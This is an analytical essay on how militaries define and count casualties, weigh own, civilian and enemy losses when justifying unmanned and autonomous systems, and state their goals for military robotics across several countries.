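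Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed on the last night of the conference. Løvold favours a treaty and is scathing about the result. Early in the week, a clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By two o'clock on Saturday morning, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the text had "elaborate" in place of "negotiate" and no longer included "prohibitions and restrictions".

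The expert group has a mandate to draft an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028. States will decide whether the text becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only after the group finishes drafting it. The Swiss president of the conference called the mandate a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules.

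## Whose casualties a casualty objective counts

Anyone who promises to minimise casualties must decide whose losses to count and what to compare the total with. Military definitions only partly help, because armed forces use different terms for harm to their own people and harm to everyone else.

### Casualties, civilian casualties and civilian harm

In everyday English, a casualty is anyone killed or hurt, on any side. Military personnel offices use the word for someone the force has lost. The U.S. Army Human Resources Command's *CMAOC Frequently Asked Questions* describes a casualty as a person "lost to an organization" for reasons including capture and encirclement by a hostile force.

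The main American rules are in the Department of Defense instruction *DoD Personnel Casualty Matters, Policies, and Procedures* (2008, amended in 2023), which defines a casualty as any person who is dead, missing, ill or injured. A soldier hospitalised with pneumonia is therefore a casualty, as is one captured unharmed, because the missing include prisoners. Although the definition refers to "any person", the reports the instruction governs concern service members, the department's civilian employees, contractors and a few related groups such as military families. They do not include local civilians or enemy fighters.

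Under this definition, an evacuation robot can save a wounded soldier's life without reducing the number of casualties, because he is already a casualty when the robot reaches him and is still one when he arrives at the hospital. A force that wants to measure the benefit of evacuation has to count deaths separately.

The Department of Defense's *DoDI 3000.17* (2023), an instruction on civilian harm, covers harm to outsiders. It defines a civilian casualty as the death or physical injury of a civilian whom the law protects as such, and excludes the department's own personnel and contractors supporting American operations. The older instruction has an enclosure on "civilian casualty reporting", but it deals with the department's own civilian staff. If a rocket kills a civilian mechanic employed by the department, the death is a civilian casualty under the older instruction but not under the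 newer one.

The wider term "civilian harm" also covers damage to civilian objects such as homes. As a matter of policy, the department also considers other effects on civilian life, such as the loss of essential services, "to the extent practicable". The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, calls the definition too narrow because its core meaning excludes these effects. A soldier who falls ill on campaign is a casualty, but a child who falls ill because bombing has cut off clean water is probably not a civilian casualty, since illness is not a physical injury.

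In targeting doctrine, collateral damage means incidental harm to people or objects that are not lawful targets, usually from an attack on a lawful target. Journalists often use the term for all civilian casualties, including the many that have a different cause. CNA (2018), which analyses military operations, found that in about half of the civilian casualties American forces caused in Afghanistan, the troops had mistaken civilians for fighters. In Kunar province in 2011, soldiers at an observation post saw figures digging on a nearby ridge, one of them apparently armed, and expected an attack. The figures were girls cutting grass with sickles, and the soldiers' fire killed one and wounded four. Limiting collateral damage alone, for instance by using smaller warheads, would do little to prevent mistakes like this.

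In American military documents, "casualties" without an adjective usually means the force's own people. The usage isn't universal, and the older instruction limits its definitions to its own purposes, so readers have to check the context. But an officer who says that a robot will reduce casualties may not be including bystanders.

The department also counts its own casualties more carefully than civilian ones. A unit must report each of its own casualties within 12 hours of learning about it, and each death gets an individual record. For civilians, the 2023 instruction requires regional commands to publish, at least quarterly, the casualties that "more likely than not" resulted from their operations. An incident that investigators think 40 per cent likely to have killed ten civilians therefore adds nothing to the total. Where commands cannot establish a number, they may give a range or an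 upper bound, and they may withhold details for security.

Counting also takes staff and political support. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the Trump administration ended the Pentagon's civilian-harm programme in 2025. The programme, which dated from 2022, called for more thorough planning before attacks, including real-time maps of where civilians were. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, report that a partial restoration seemed possible by August 2026.

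The same month, the Pentagon acknowledged that its operations had killed 153 civilians in 2025. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) notes that the figure leaves out deaths from air strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. The administration has treated the people on those boats as combatants in a conflict with drug cartels, a classification that many lawyers dispute. Counting them as combatants lowers the civilian total without reducing the number of people killed.

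### From a force's own soldiers to the enemy's wounded

The narrowest objective counts only a country's own troops. Including allies can greatly increase the count, since far more Afghan soldiers and police died than Americans fighting beside them. Near Basra in March 2003, two American aircraft attacked British vehicles by mistake, killing one soldier and wounding four, none of whom would be counted if the United States included only American losses.

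A force's count of its own losses should also include people killed by its own weapons. CNA attributes 19 of 109 American casualties in the 2003 invasion of Iraq to friendly fire, though the total seems to include only deaths. In one incident, a Patriot air-defence system misclassified a returning Navy fighter as a ballistic missile. The operator switched the firing units to their operating mode, and seconds later the system fired automatically and killed the pilot.

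Contractors are easier to overlook. American forces must report contractors wounded in action, but only the next of kin or the employer may release the news to the public. Robots need technicians, and companies often supply them. The military death toll may fall when a robot takes over a soldier's job, even if a contractor dies repairing it.

Operating a vehicle remotely does not always keep the operator out of danger. Many Ukrainian drone pilots work within reach of enemy drones and artillery. A Reaper crew on another continent is physically safe, but some drone operators develop post-traumatic stress after watching people for long periods and then killing them. The American definition of a casualty is broad enough to include psychological illness, but combat fatigue is classed as non-hostile, and a count of soldiers wounded in action would miss almost all of these cases.

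A casualty objective may need to give different weights to people in the same group. In *Collateral kids*, Provost and Wijenayake argue that commanders should weigh harm to a child more heavily than harm to an adult, because the law of war gives children special protection.

Enemy fighters are lawful targets, and a commander may regard their deaths as the purpose of an operation. Some legal scholars want to give weight to fighters' lives too, and to drop the presumption from the law that attacking them is always necessary. The law already forbids attacks on fighters who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. But they do not become civilians, so a machine that shot surrendering soldiers would not add to the count of civilian casualties. The proportionality rule leaves combatants out, so a commander planning a second strike on a damaged vehicle may not have to weigh the deaths of wounded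 fighters lying around it. Some lawyers argue that the rule should protect them.

### A weighted objective

A planner can make these choices explicit by writing the objective as a weighted sum:

J = w_o·L_o + w_c·L_c + w_e·L_e

L_o, L_c and L_e are the expected losses among the force's own people, civilians and the enemy. Each w is the weight the planner gives to one loss in that group, and the best option has the lowest J. A weight of zero leaves that group out of the total. A force that regards enemy losses as a gain in themselves gives them a negative weight.

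Suppose a commander can attack a defended village in three ways. The figures are invented. The last three columns give J with each included group given a weight of one.

| Option | Own losses | Civilian losses | Enemy losses | J, own only | J, own and civilian | J, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed assault | 20 | 3 | 10 | 20 | 23 | 33 |
| Unmanned assault with heavy fire | 2 | 25 | 40 | 2 | 27 | 67 |
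| Unmanned assault that fires only when fired upon | 6 | 4 | 35 | 6 | 10 | 45 |

Commanders who count different groups could choose different attacks and each truthfully say that they had minimised casualties. If a commander counts only their own side's losses, heavy fire is best, with 2 casualties. If they also count civilians, the restrained unmanned assault is best, with 10. If they count all three groups equally, the crewed assault is best, with 33, because it causes far fewer enemy casualties.

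If the planner leaves out enemy casualties and gives each of the force's own soldiers a weight of one, the restrained assault is best across a wide range of civilian weights, from about 0.19 to 14. Below that range heavy fire is best, and above it the crewed assault is best. The choice is more sensitive to the weight given to enemy fighters. If soldiers and civilians each have a weight of one, the crewed assault becomes best once an enemy fighter counts for slightly more than half a soldier.

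The result also depends on what counts as a loss. An army counts its captured soldiers as casualties, so the 35 enemy losses in the restrained assault could include prisoners. If 20 of the 35 surrendered unharmed, and the planner counted only the dead and injured, J for all three groups would fall from 45 to 25. The restrained assault would then have a lower J than the crewed one, assuming the crewed assault took no prisoners.

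Weights matter only when sparing one group means more casualties in another, which is not always the case. From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan planned operations with more attention to civilians and studied normal daily life in an area so that troops would not mistake it for hostile activity. CNA reports that civilian casualties fell with no apparent increase in the force's own casualties or harm to its missions. A planner should look for changes like these before deciding how to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' lives.

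### Winning, caps and strict priority

A commander who wanted only to minimise losses in the battle would not attack the village at all, since not attacking gives a total of zero whatever positive weights are used. In practice, armed forces minimise losses subject to winning, and this condition can change the ranking. If the restrained machines were unlikely to take the village, a commander who counted own and civilian losses equally would have to discard that option and send in the crews, with a total of 23 against 27 for heavy fire. The ranking also depends on what counts as winning. If surrounding the village would achieve the same purpose, the commander might need none of the three assaults.

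Alternatively, the force could set a cap on civilian losses and minimise its own losses within it. With a cap of five, the commander would choose the restrained assault and lose six soldiers. Lowering the cap to three would leave only the crewed assault, which would lose 20 soldiers. A cap of 25 would allow heavy fire again, and the rule would give the commander no reason to stay below the limit.

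Strict priority means comparing the options by one group's casualties first and considering other groups' casualties only to break a tie. If the commander's own soldiers come first, the commander must choose heavy fire, even if it would kill 2,500 civilians. If civilians come first, the commander must choose the crewed assault, losing 14 more soldiers than in the restrained assault to spare one civilian. Both results are hard to accept, and philosophers disagree about how far soldiers should risk their lives for civilians.

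### Fewer casualties than what?

A claim to have reduced casualties needs an account of what would have happened otherwise. Compared with the crewed assault, heavy unmanned fire spares 18 soldiers and adds 22 civilian losses. Compared with the restrained unmanned assault, it spares only four soldiers and adds 21 civilian losses.

The crewed attack is the natural baseline if the commander would otherwise have ordered it. But if 20 losses would have been too many to justify attacking the village, the alternative was no attack, and either unmanned assault would add losses in every column. The same problem applies to whole wars if lower losses make wars more frequent or longer.

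Staying put can also lead to deaths. Suppose that, without an attack, the enemy in the village would keep shelling the area and over the next month kill five of the commander's soldiers and ten civilians, a total of 15. The restrained assault, with ten, would still be worthwhile if it ended the shelling, but the other two would cause more deaths than waiting. Planners would also have to consider what would happen after that month.

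The most useful baseline for judging autonomy is usually the same machine under remote control. Suppose that the restrained assault used autonomous machines, and that with remotely controlled ones the attacker would have lost one more soldier, seven in all, because an operator had to work closer to the enemy. Of the 14 losses the attacker avoided compared with the crewed assault, 13 would then be due to taking people out of the vehicles and only one to autonomy.

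CNA cites a study of Afghanistan in which armed drones had a rate of civilian casualty incidents ten times that of crewed aircraft. Many people had expected drones to harm fewer civilians because of their high-resolution cameras and precise weapons. CNA attributes the difference to how forces used the drones, including a complex command structure and poor exchange of information between units, which a comparison of equipment alone would have missed. The finding is limited to one period and setting. A rate of incidents also doesn't measure how many people each incident harmed, and drones may have flown different missions from crewed aircraft.

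CNA recommends comparing how often autonomous weapons attack the wrong people with how often other weapons do. This is a better test than asking whether an autonomous weapon ever makes mistakes, since soldiers make them too. A fair comparison would have to match the missions and surroundings.

### Danger to one's own forces in judging proportionality

The proportionality rule in the law of war works roughly like a cap on expected civilian harm that rises with the expected military advantage. The law does not require a commander to minimise a weighted sum of casualties. It is disputed whether military advantage includes the safety of the attacker's own forces. If it does, an attack that protects more of the attacker's soldiers may lawfully cause more civilian harm.

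In *The Principle of Proportionality*, Geiss sets out the disagreement over whether military advantage includes the safety of the attacker's own forces. On ratifying Additional Protocol I, Australia declared its understanding that military advantage does include "the security of attacking forces". The legal scholar Michael Schmitt likewise considers the survival of personnel and equipment relevant. There is a sound military reason for this view, since soldiers who survive one attack are available for the next. No commander would regard losing half a company as irrelevant to whether an attack was worthwhile.

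Critics fear that the argument has no natural limit. Stefan Oeter warns that the more technology allows a force to keep its personnel out of danger, the more collateral damage the force will tend to accept to spare them. Yves Sandoz argues that the absolute security of one's own soldiers does not justify heavy civilian casualties. This objection to absolute security is persuasive, but it still allows soldiers' safety some weight.

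No court or treaty has settled how far a commander must expose troops to danger to limit civilian casualties. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia listed the question as unresolved. *Proportionality in military force at war's multiple levels*, by Bohrer and Mark Osiel, also finds that international law is unclear on how far a state may go to protect its soldiers at civilians' expense.

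The case for counting force protection is strongest when the target is endangering the troops. Geiss compares a tank attacking soldiers with the same tank driving through a village. If force protection counts, destroying the tank during its attack gives a greater advantage, because it also saves the soldiers under fire. The number and military importance of those soldiers may matter too, so protecting 500 would count for more than protecting five.

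The safety gained by choosing one method of attack over another is harder to count. Every commander has to predict what an attack will do, but this count also requires predicting what would have happened in an attack that never takes place. Geiss treats these as different kinds of uncertainty. The baseline problem also arises here. In the village example, heavy fire spares 18 soldiers compared with sending in the crews, but only four compared with the restrained assault, which was also available. A commander who defended the 25 civilian losses from heavy fire by citing the 18 would be overstating the number of soldiers spared.

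Experts convened by the ICRC in 2016 agreed that a "concrete" advantage must be real and cannot rest on hope or speculation. Most also thought that its weight depends on how likely it is. For example, a 50 per cent chance that an enemy commander is in a building would justify less civilian harm than his confirmed presence. Applied to force protection, this approach would give significant weight to protecting a platoon under fire and very little to a vague expectation that soldiers will be safer next month. Some experts would disregard longer-term advantages, while others would count them if the attack directly caused them.

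An attack can also protect civilians, for instance by destroying a rocket launcher aimed at a town. The Lieber Institute's *Civilian Protection as an Element of Military Advantage in Determining Proportionality* notes that military manuals rarely address whether commanders may count the harm prevented, and that the few experts who have considered the question disagree. If commanders may count it, the lives saved in the town could justify some civilian losses near the launcher.

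Danger to troops can also count under the rule of precautions, which requires only what is feasible. Britain understands "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances, including military considerations, so a commander could argue that a precaution is not feasible if it would mean losing too many soldiers. In the village, the restrained assault would lose four more soldiers than heavy fire and spare 21 civilians. If it could take the village, the commander would struggle to argue that it was not feasible.

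When the attacking machines are uncrewed, there are often fewer soldiers whose safety could justify additional civilian harm, although nearby operators and troops following behind may still be at risk. A force may also want to protect the machines, since losing one can weaken a unit, and Schmitt's view covers equipment as well as personnel. But if a robot fires early only to avoid being destroyed and a civilian dies as a result, the force has traded a life for equipment.

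## What military documents give as the goal

Military laws, strategies and speeches usually name several goals together, and readers have to work out whose losses, if anyone's, are meant. Armed forces do not publish anything as exact as a weighted sum of casualties. The United States has a long public record on the subject, and an early landmark is a law whose main sponsor argued for it almost entirely in terms of casualties.

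### Congress's one-third targets

In 2000, Congress set the American armed forces a goal of making one-third of their operational deep-strike aircraft unmanned by 2010, and one-third of their operational ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015 (section 220 of the defence authorisation act for 2001). Deep-strike aircraft attack targets far inside enemy territory, often through strong air defences.

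The idea came from John Warner, a Virginia Republican who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee. Inside Defense reported that at a budget hearing he proposed to Defense Secretary William Cohen that the military replace a third of its tactical aircraft and ground combat vehicles within ten years. Congress adopted easier targets, which covered a narrower class of aircraft and gave the Army about five more years.

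In an interview quoted in Government Executive's *Senate chairman pushes unmanned warfare* (2000), Warner listed almost half a million killed in the Second World War, over 35,000 in Korea and more than 50,000 in Vietnam, and contrasted these figures with zero combat deaths in the Kosovo war of 1999. He concluded that the country would never again accept losses on the old scale, so unmanned vehicles should take over the riskiest missions. His argument rests as much on a prediction about voters as on concern for soldiers, and if the prediction is right, a country must keep its losses low to be able to fight at all.

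Kosovo is an awkward example for the argument because NATO avoided combat deaths there without unmanned bombers. It bombed Yugoslavia mostly with crewed aircraft, whose pilots stayed above about 15,000 feet for much of the campaign to avoid guns and shoulder-fired missiles. Flying high would not have protected an army fighting on the ground, however. Warner also counted only one side's deaths. Human Rights Watch estimated that the bombing killed about 500 Yugoslav civilians.

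Section 220 does not mention casualties. It specifies "unmanned, remotely controlled technology", so it supports removing the crew but is no argument for autonomy. The defence industry had its own reasons to welcome the plan, for which Warner wanted to add $200 million to $300 million to the budget. A senator had the Congressional Record reprint an article by Kent Kresa, the head of the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman. Kresa complained that institutions had shown too little determination to use the technology already within reach.

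The armed forces missed both targets. In 2010 they had no operational unmanned aircraft designed for deep strike. The Pentagon had ended its main joint programme for developing one in 2006, and the armed Predators and Reapers it used in Iraq and Afghanistan were too slow to survive against modern air defences. In 2015 the Army had thousands of robots for bomb disposal and scouting but no operational unmanned combat vehicles. It had planned to build some under Future Combat Systems, but the Pentagon cancelled that modernisation programme in 2009.

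Counting all military aircraft would have made the result look much better. In 2012 the Congressional Research Service calculated that unmanned aircraft made up 31 per cent of all American military aircraft, up from 5 per cent in 2005. Most of these were Ravens, small aircraft that a soldier launches by hand to see over the next hill. A Raven may save a scout's life, which is the kind of result Warner wanted, but it does not replace a bomber crew. The unmanned share of a fleet is a poor guide to casualties avoided because it depends on how many machines a force buys, not on how dangerous their jobs were for people.

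According to *Senators love robots* (2006), nobody had expected the military to meet Warner's goal literally. His committee nevertheless proposed a stricter rule for new equipment that year, and Congress enacted it. The rule required anyone developing a new crewed system to obtain certification that an unmanned one could not meet the requirements. This shifted the burden of proof from supporters of unmanned systems to their opponents. The provision gave no reason for preferring unmanned systems.

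The Vindicator's *U.S. MILITARY Robots take on warrior roles* quotes Thomas Killion, then the Army's deputy assistant secretary for research and technology, who told a conference of companies selling unmanned systems that he wanted the systems to go where the Army did not want to risk "our precious soldiers". The Pentagon's four-yearly strategic review had just set another target, for 45 per cent of the Air Force's future long-range bombers to be able to fly without anyone aboard, but gave no date.

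### The Pentagon's roadmaps

From 2000 onwards, the Pentagon also published roadmaps setting out its plans for unmanned systems over roughly the next 25 years. The 2005 edition, which covered aircraft, gave reasons for removing the crew from "dull, dirty and dangerous" missions. For dull missions, the reason was that machines stay alert longer. Fatigue had been the main problem for B-2 bomber crews who flew 30-hour round trips from Missouri to bomb Serbia, for example. For dirty missions, such as flying through contaminated air, and for dangerous ones, the roadmap cited "the lower political and human cost if the mission is lost" and a better chance of success.

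The human cost in that passage is the loss of aircrew. The political cost may include their capture, as when the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960 and put its pilot, Francis Gary Powers, on trial. The American definition of a casualty includes prisoners, so an unmanned aircraft avoids that kind of casualty too. But only two of the three Ds concern harm to the crew, so the phrase as a whole is not a promise to save lives.

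The Pentagon's 2011 roadmap covered unmanned vehicles on land, at sea and in the air. It listed the advantages of unmanned technologies as "persistence, size, speed, maneuverability, and reduced risk to human life". It did not specify whose life. The phrase could include bystanders, although taking the crew out of a vehicle is only certain to remove the risk to the crew. Officials also planned to reduce human control gradually, for reasons that had little to do with casualties. They expected autonomy to reduce the need for operators, make machines less dependent on constant high-speed data links and shorten the time between detecting something and acting on it.

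The Pentagon's Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap for 2017 to 2042 has four themes, according to the Congressional Research Service: interoperability, autonomy, secure networks and collaboration between people and machines. Its stated purpose was to align the services' programmes and avoid duplicated work. A separate joint concept from 2016 described how teams of people and robots should give commanders more options by 2035. Casualty reduction is not one of the roadmap's four themes, but its absence is weak evidence that officials had stopped caring about it. By 2018 the Pentagon owned thousands of unmanned systems and needed less to justify them than to make them work together.

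### The Army's strategy and the aim of robots making first contact

The Army wrote more about soldiers' safety in its 2017 strategy for robotic and autonomous systems. The strategy's five objectives were to increase awareness of the surroundings, lighten soldiers' physical and mental workload, improve supply, help units move and manoeuvre, and protect the force. Protection meant keeping soldiers further from enemy units and artillery and putting fewer people at risk in convoys. The protection objective covered American soldiers and included no figure for the casualties the Army expected to avoid.

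Some of the other objectives could also save soldiers' lives. The Congressional Research Service lists bomb disposal, clearing routes, breaching obstacles and scouting for chemical or nuclear contamination as extremely dangerous jobs in which robots could greatly reduce troops' exposure. A remotely controlled machine can do most of these jobs. The Army also wanted autonomy because it expected faster opponents, crowded cities and poor communications, and because an operator who must steer a robot continuously can do little else.

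Robots may also free soldiers for other work. The same Congressional Research Service report quotes a forecast that a land battlegroup in 2030 could have as few as 250 to 300 soldiers and several thousand robots. The forecasters expected the soldiers no longer needed to move into intelligence, training, planning and command. Fewer soldiers would then be in danger, but if a force used them to form more combat units instead, the number at risk might hardly change.

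A vehicle with no crew on board may still carry passengers who are at risk. The Army planned to replace its Bradley infantry fighting vehicle with one that a crew could operate from inside or by remote control. The Congressional Research Service points out that infantry riding in a vehicle under remote control could be unduly vulnerable to enemy fire if the link failed.

The Army later described its aim more simply, saying that robots rather than soldiers should make first contact with the enemy. General James Rainey, who led the Army's modernisation command, argued from 2023 that the Army should stop trading blood for first contact. The idea extends an old tactical rule that commanders should meet the enemy with the smallest possible part of their force, so that an ambush catches only a few scouts and the rest are free to respond. If a robot goes first, the ambush might not catch any soldiers.

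The first-contact aim is defined by a moment in a battle and a group of people to protect, which makes it more specific than anything in the roadmaps. An evaluator could count how often a machine was in front when the shooting started and record what happened to the soldiers behind it. Remote control would be enough to meet this aim. The aim doesn't cover enemy soldiers, who reveal their positions by firing at the robot and may come under artillery fire as a result. It also doesn't cover civilians, although the first people a robot meets in a village may well be residents.

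American commanders in Europe have applied a similar idea to a whole border. At a May hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), a senator praised U.S. Army Europe's concept for NATO's eastern flank, a "largely unmanned tripwire" combined with missile defences and long-range strikes. In the Cold War, a tripwire was a small force of soldiers whose deaths would have drawn their country into a war, and this prospect helped deter an attack. Machines can raise the alarm and slow an invader without anyone dying, but their loss is less likely to commit a government to war.

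The Army Research Laboratory, where Troy Kelley developed the SS-RICS robot controller, still describes protection as one aim of its work. The U.S. Army's *Army advances research in robotics, AI and autonomy* (2025) gives the purpose of the laboratory's partnerships as "to help protect and support the Soldier". The projects include a robot that surveys battle damage and reports in ordinary language, vehicles that drive themselves through dense vegetation, and tools that let soldiers find out why a robot has departed from its plan and correct it. The survey robot could save a soldier from having to inspect a damaged position in person. The laboratory sets no casualty target for any of the projects and gives technological superiority as another purpose.

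### The Autonomous Warfare Command

In 2026, senior American officials instead described their aims in terms of dominance and lethality. The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued an artificial intelligence strategy in January under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". In April, U.S. Southern Command, which is responsible for Central and South America and the Caribbean, announced its own autonomous warfare command. DefenseScoop reported that the new command would use unmanned platforms in support of a "ready, capable, and lethal fighting force".

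In June, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created a single manager for most unmanned programmes. He gave his reasons in a memo, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026). Hegseth argued that adversaries together produce millions of unmanned systems a year, that fielding such systems at scale was essential to "maintaining decisive military advantage", and that the United States had been slow to do it. He wanted the systems to be cheap and told every part of the department that speed was "paramount". The memo does not give reducing casualties in any group as a goal.

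The manager's reporting requirements also don't mention casualties. Within 90 days of taking office, the manager must establish each programme's cost, schedule, resources, personnel, industrial performance and "operational impacts". The manager must also regularly update the deputy secretary on progress, production milestones and the results of operational tests. Operational impacts could include soldiers' lives saved, but nobody is required to count them. But the manager sets safety certification standards and can stop any system from being fielded, which could prevent some accidental deaths.

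Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command in a speech at the Marine base in Quantico on 30 September 2026. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports him saying that the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt". Operators would work with engineers and entrepreneurs, and more of the money and decisions would move to front-line units. *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future* (Turse, 2026) quotes another passage of the speech, calling for masses of drones and other "autonomous attritable systems" that would "flip the cost exchange". Attritable means cheap enough for a force to accept losing. The passages that Vincent and Turse quote from the speech do not mention casualties.

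The same is true of the command's approved mission, which Vincent quotes from a memo of 30 November. The command is to lead the department in autonomous warfare by working with industry to build and sustain affordable unmanned capabilities at scale. These should "deliver persistent combat power, while winning the cost exchange". In an open letter in October, the leaders of Project Agincourt, the team setting up the command, said they would judge the work's success by how quickly an operational problem received a fielded solution that could be scaled up, according to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

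A cost exchange compares what one side spends with what the other loses. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, and a long-range attack drone of the kind Russia launches at Ukrainian cities costs perhaps $35,000. Using a Patriot to shoot down one such drone on its way to a barracks might save 50 soldiers, but the interceptor costs more than 100 times as much as the drone. A cheap interceptor drone could save the same soldiers and cost less than the drone it destroys, which is a good reason to want one. But a force that judged its defences only by cost exchange would count the Patriot shot as a failure.

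The Army's acting secretary, Adam Telle, came closer to talking about casualties. The day after Hegseth's speech, he ordered the creation of an Army command for autonomous systems. He told Demarest (2026), in *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push*, that its purpose was to "destroy the enemy" and to ensure that the Army "never enters a fair fight". A fight is unfair in this sense when one side can hurt the other at little risk to itself, so Telle was partly promising to protect the Army's own forces. The aim of destroying the enemy would give enemy losses a negative weight in a weighted sum of casualties. Telle's priorities for the year included autonomous firepower and targeting, as well as machines for breaching obstacles and resupplying troops by water.

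The emphasis has changed considerably since Warner, who presented unmanned vehicles as the answer to casualties that the country would no longer accept. The 2026 texts present them as the answer to an opponent who can produce more weapons more cheaply. Casualties may go unmentioned partly because a mission statement is only a sentence or two long and armies generally describe their missions in terms of winning. Officials may also regard fewer American dead as too obvious a goal to mention.

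### Other governments' reasons

Ukraine's government speaks openly about both saving its own soldiers and killing Russian ones. Its defence ministry counts robot missions as soldiers' lives potentially saved. In January 2026 the new defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a goal of killing 50,000 Russian soldiers a month, up from about 35,000 the month before, with drones doing much of the killing. Both aims serve the survival of a country invaded by a larger army, but the ministry's figures for supply and evacuation reflect only the first. Ukraine is also short of infantry, so a robot that carries ammunition is useful even on a route where nobody would have died.

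Russia has described its aims mainly in terms of military power. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2018 that a Russian government committee had reportedly approved a plan for remotely controlled and autonomous platforms to provide 30 per cent of the country's combat power by 2030. Like Warner's targets, the plan specifies a share of the force but no casualty figure. The machines of the time gave only limited protection to their operators, who had to stay within artillery range. An operator could control the Uran-9, a small robotic tank, from up to three kilometres away, and the larger Vikhr from up to ten.

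President Vladimir Putin suggested in 2017 that future wars might end once one side's drones had destroyed the other's, because the loser would have no choice but to surrender. Few people would die in such a war. In Ukraine, however, both sides have used drones to attack soldiers as well as machines. At the UN talks in 2019, Russia made a separate argument for autonomy, saying that highly automated weapons could aim more accurately and hit fewer civilians by mistake. The 30 per cent plan does not cover civilians.

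Chinese officers write about "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI shapes planning, command and weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who led the military's science and technology commission, warned that those who did not disrupt would be disrupted. The service also cites reports that China could use unmanned systems to maintain a constant presence in disputed waters. The goal there is endurance, since crews need rest and ships have to return to port. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, written for other governments, China called on states to reduce collateral casualties and other human losses. The paper presents this as a condition on using the technology rather than a reason to develop it.

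Britain's Strategic Defence Review of 2025 set the Army a goal of becoming ten times more lethal. It recommended a mix in which crewed platforms would provide 20 per cent of the force's capability, reusable uncrewed systems 40 per cent, and consumables such as shells, missiles and one-way attack drones the other 40 per cent. The crewed platforms would control much of the rest. This mix would put people inside a smaller share of the Army's equipment, which could protect soldiers, but the headline goal was lethality.

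Israel has long used unmanned vehicles for border patrols, including the Guardium near Gaza. Its diplomats have told the UN talks that autonomous weapons might comply with the law of war better than soldiers do and could bring humanitarian as well as military advantages. The United States made this case more fully in a 2018 paper. Both governments were resisting a ban at the time, which is reason to examine the argument carefully but not to dismiss it.

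South Korea is the clearest example of manpower shortage as a motive. Its armed forces shrank from about 560,000 people in 2019 to about 450,000 in 2025, as fewer young men reached conscription age. The defence ministry's 2023 reform plan, Defense Innovation 4.0, called for mixed units of soldiers and unmanned systems to make up for the missing troops while keeping casualties low. The country had experimented with replacing guards much earlier with the SGR-A1, a $200,000 sentry that stands along the border with North Korea and has cameras, a machine gun or grenade launcher, and a loudspeaker to challenge intruders. After reports in 2007 that it had a fully autonomous mode, its manufacturer, Samsung, and South Korean officials insisted that a person had to decide to fire.

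A military might buy the same robots because it is short of soldiers or because it wants to protect them, but its reason would affect which jobs it gave the robots first. Using them to guard a quiet border helps mainly with a shortage, because the work takes many people and kills few. A force that mainly wanted to reduce casualties would start with clearing minefields, which may kill several of the few people who do it.

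### How the goals compare

The table lists the goals given in the main texts. In the last column, "crew" means that the text supports taking people out of the vehicle or the danger area, and "autonomy" means that it supports giving software more of the work.

| Text | Goals named | Whose casualties | Crew or autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 220, 2000 | One-third of two fleets unmanned | None in the law; American forces in Warner's argument | Crew |
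| Aircraft roadmap, 2005 | Alertness, lower cost of failure, success | Aircrew | Crew |
| Unmanned systems roadmap, 2011 | Persistence, size, speed, manoeuvrability, less risk to life | Unspecified | Both, for different reasons |
| Army strategy, 2017 | Awareness, lighter workload, supply, movement, protection | American soldiers | Both |
| First-contact aim, from 2023 | Machines meet the enemy first | American soldiers | Crew |
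| Hegseth's memo, June 2026 | Low cost, scale, speed, military advantage | None | Both, with no casualty argument |
| Autonomous Warfare Command's mission, November 2026 | Combat power, cost exchange | None | Both, with no casualty argument |
| Ukraine's mission figures, 2026 | Supply and evacuation by robot | Ukrainian soldiers | Crew |
| Fedorov's target, 2026 | 50,000 Russian soldiers killed a month | Enemy soldiers, as losses to increase | Neither directly |
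| Russia's plan for 2030 | 30 per cent of combat power | None | Both |
| Russia's UN paper, 2019 | Accuracy | Civilians | Autonomy |
| China's position paper, 2021 | Lawful and limited use | Civilians and others | Neither; sets conditions |
| Britain's defence review, 2025 | Lethality, larger uncrewed share | None in the headline goal | Crew |
| Israel's UN statements | Compliance with the law, military advantage | Mainly civilians | Autonomy |
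| South Korea's reform plan, 2023 | Replacing missing troops, low casualties | South Korean soldiers | Both |

The audience seems to explain much of the pattern. Reducing civilian casualties appears as a goal mostly in papers that diplomats wrote for other governments, in a debate about whether to restrict autonomous weapons. Reducing casualties among soldiers appears in texts written for the armed forces and the voting public they recruit from. The two American texts from 2026, which concern procurement and organisation, give neither as a goal. A government can sincerely hold all these aims and mention each where it is most persuasive, so one document is a poor guide to its overall thinking. Its spending and practice may also differ from its stated aims.

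Reducing casualties is much more central to the arguments for removing the crew than to the arguments for autonomy. When governments connect autonomy with casualties, they usually claim that it can reduce harm to civilians. Otherwise they tend to justify it by the need for speed, a shortage of operators or unreliable communication links.

### Where speed, mass and endurance help or hurt

These other goals can work for or against casualty reduction, depending on the task. Speed matters most in defence against missiles. The Congressional Research Service quotes an argument that even supporters of human control accept that it is impossible when a response must be instant. A gun that fires automatically at an incoming missile may save everyone on a ship, but the same speed in an attack on a building would leave less time to find out who is inside.

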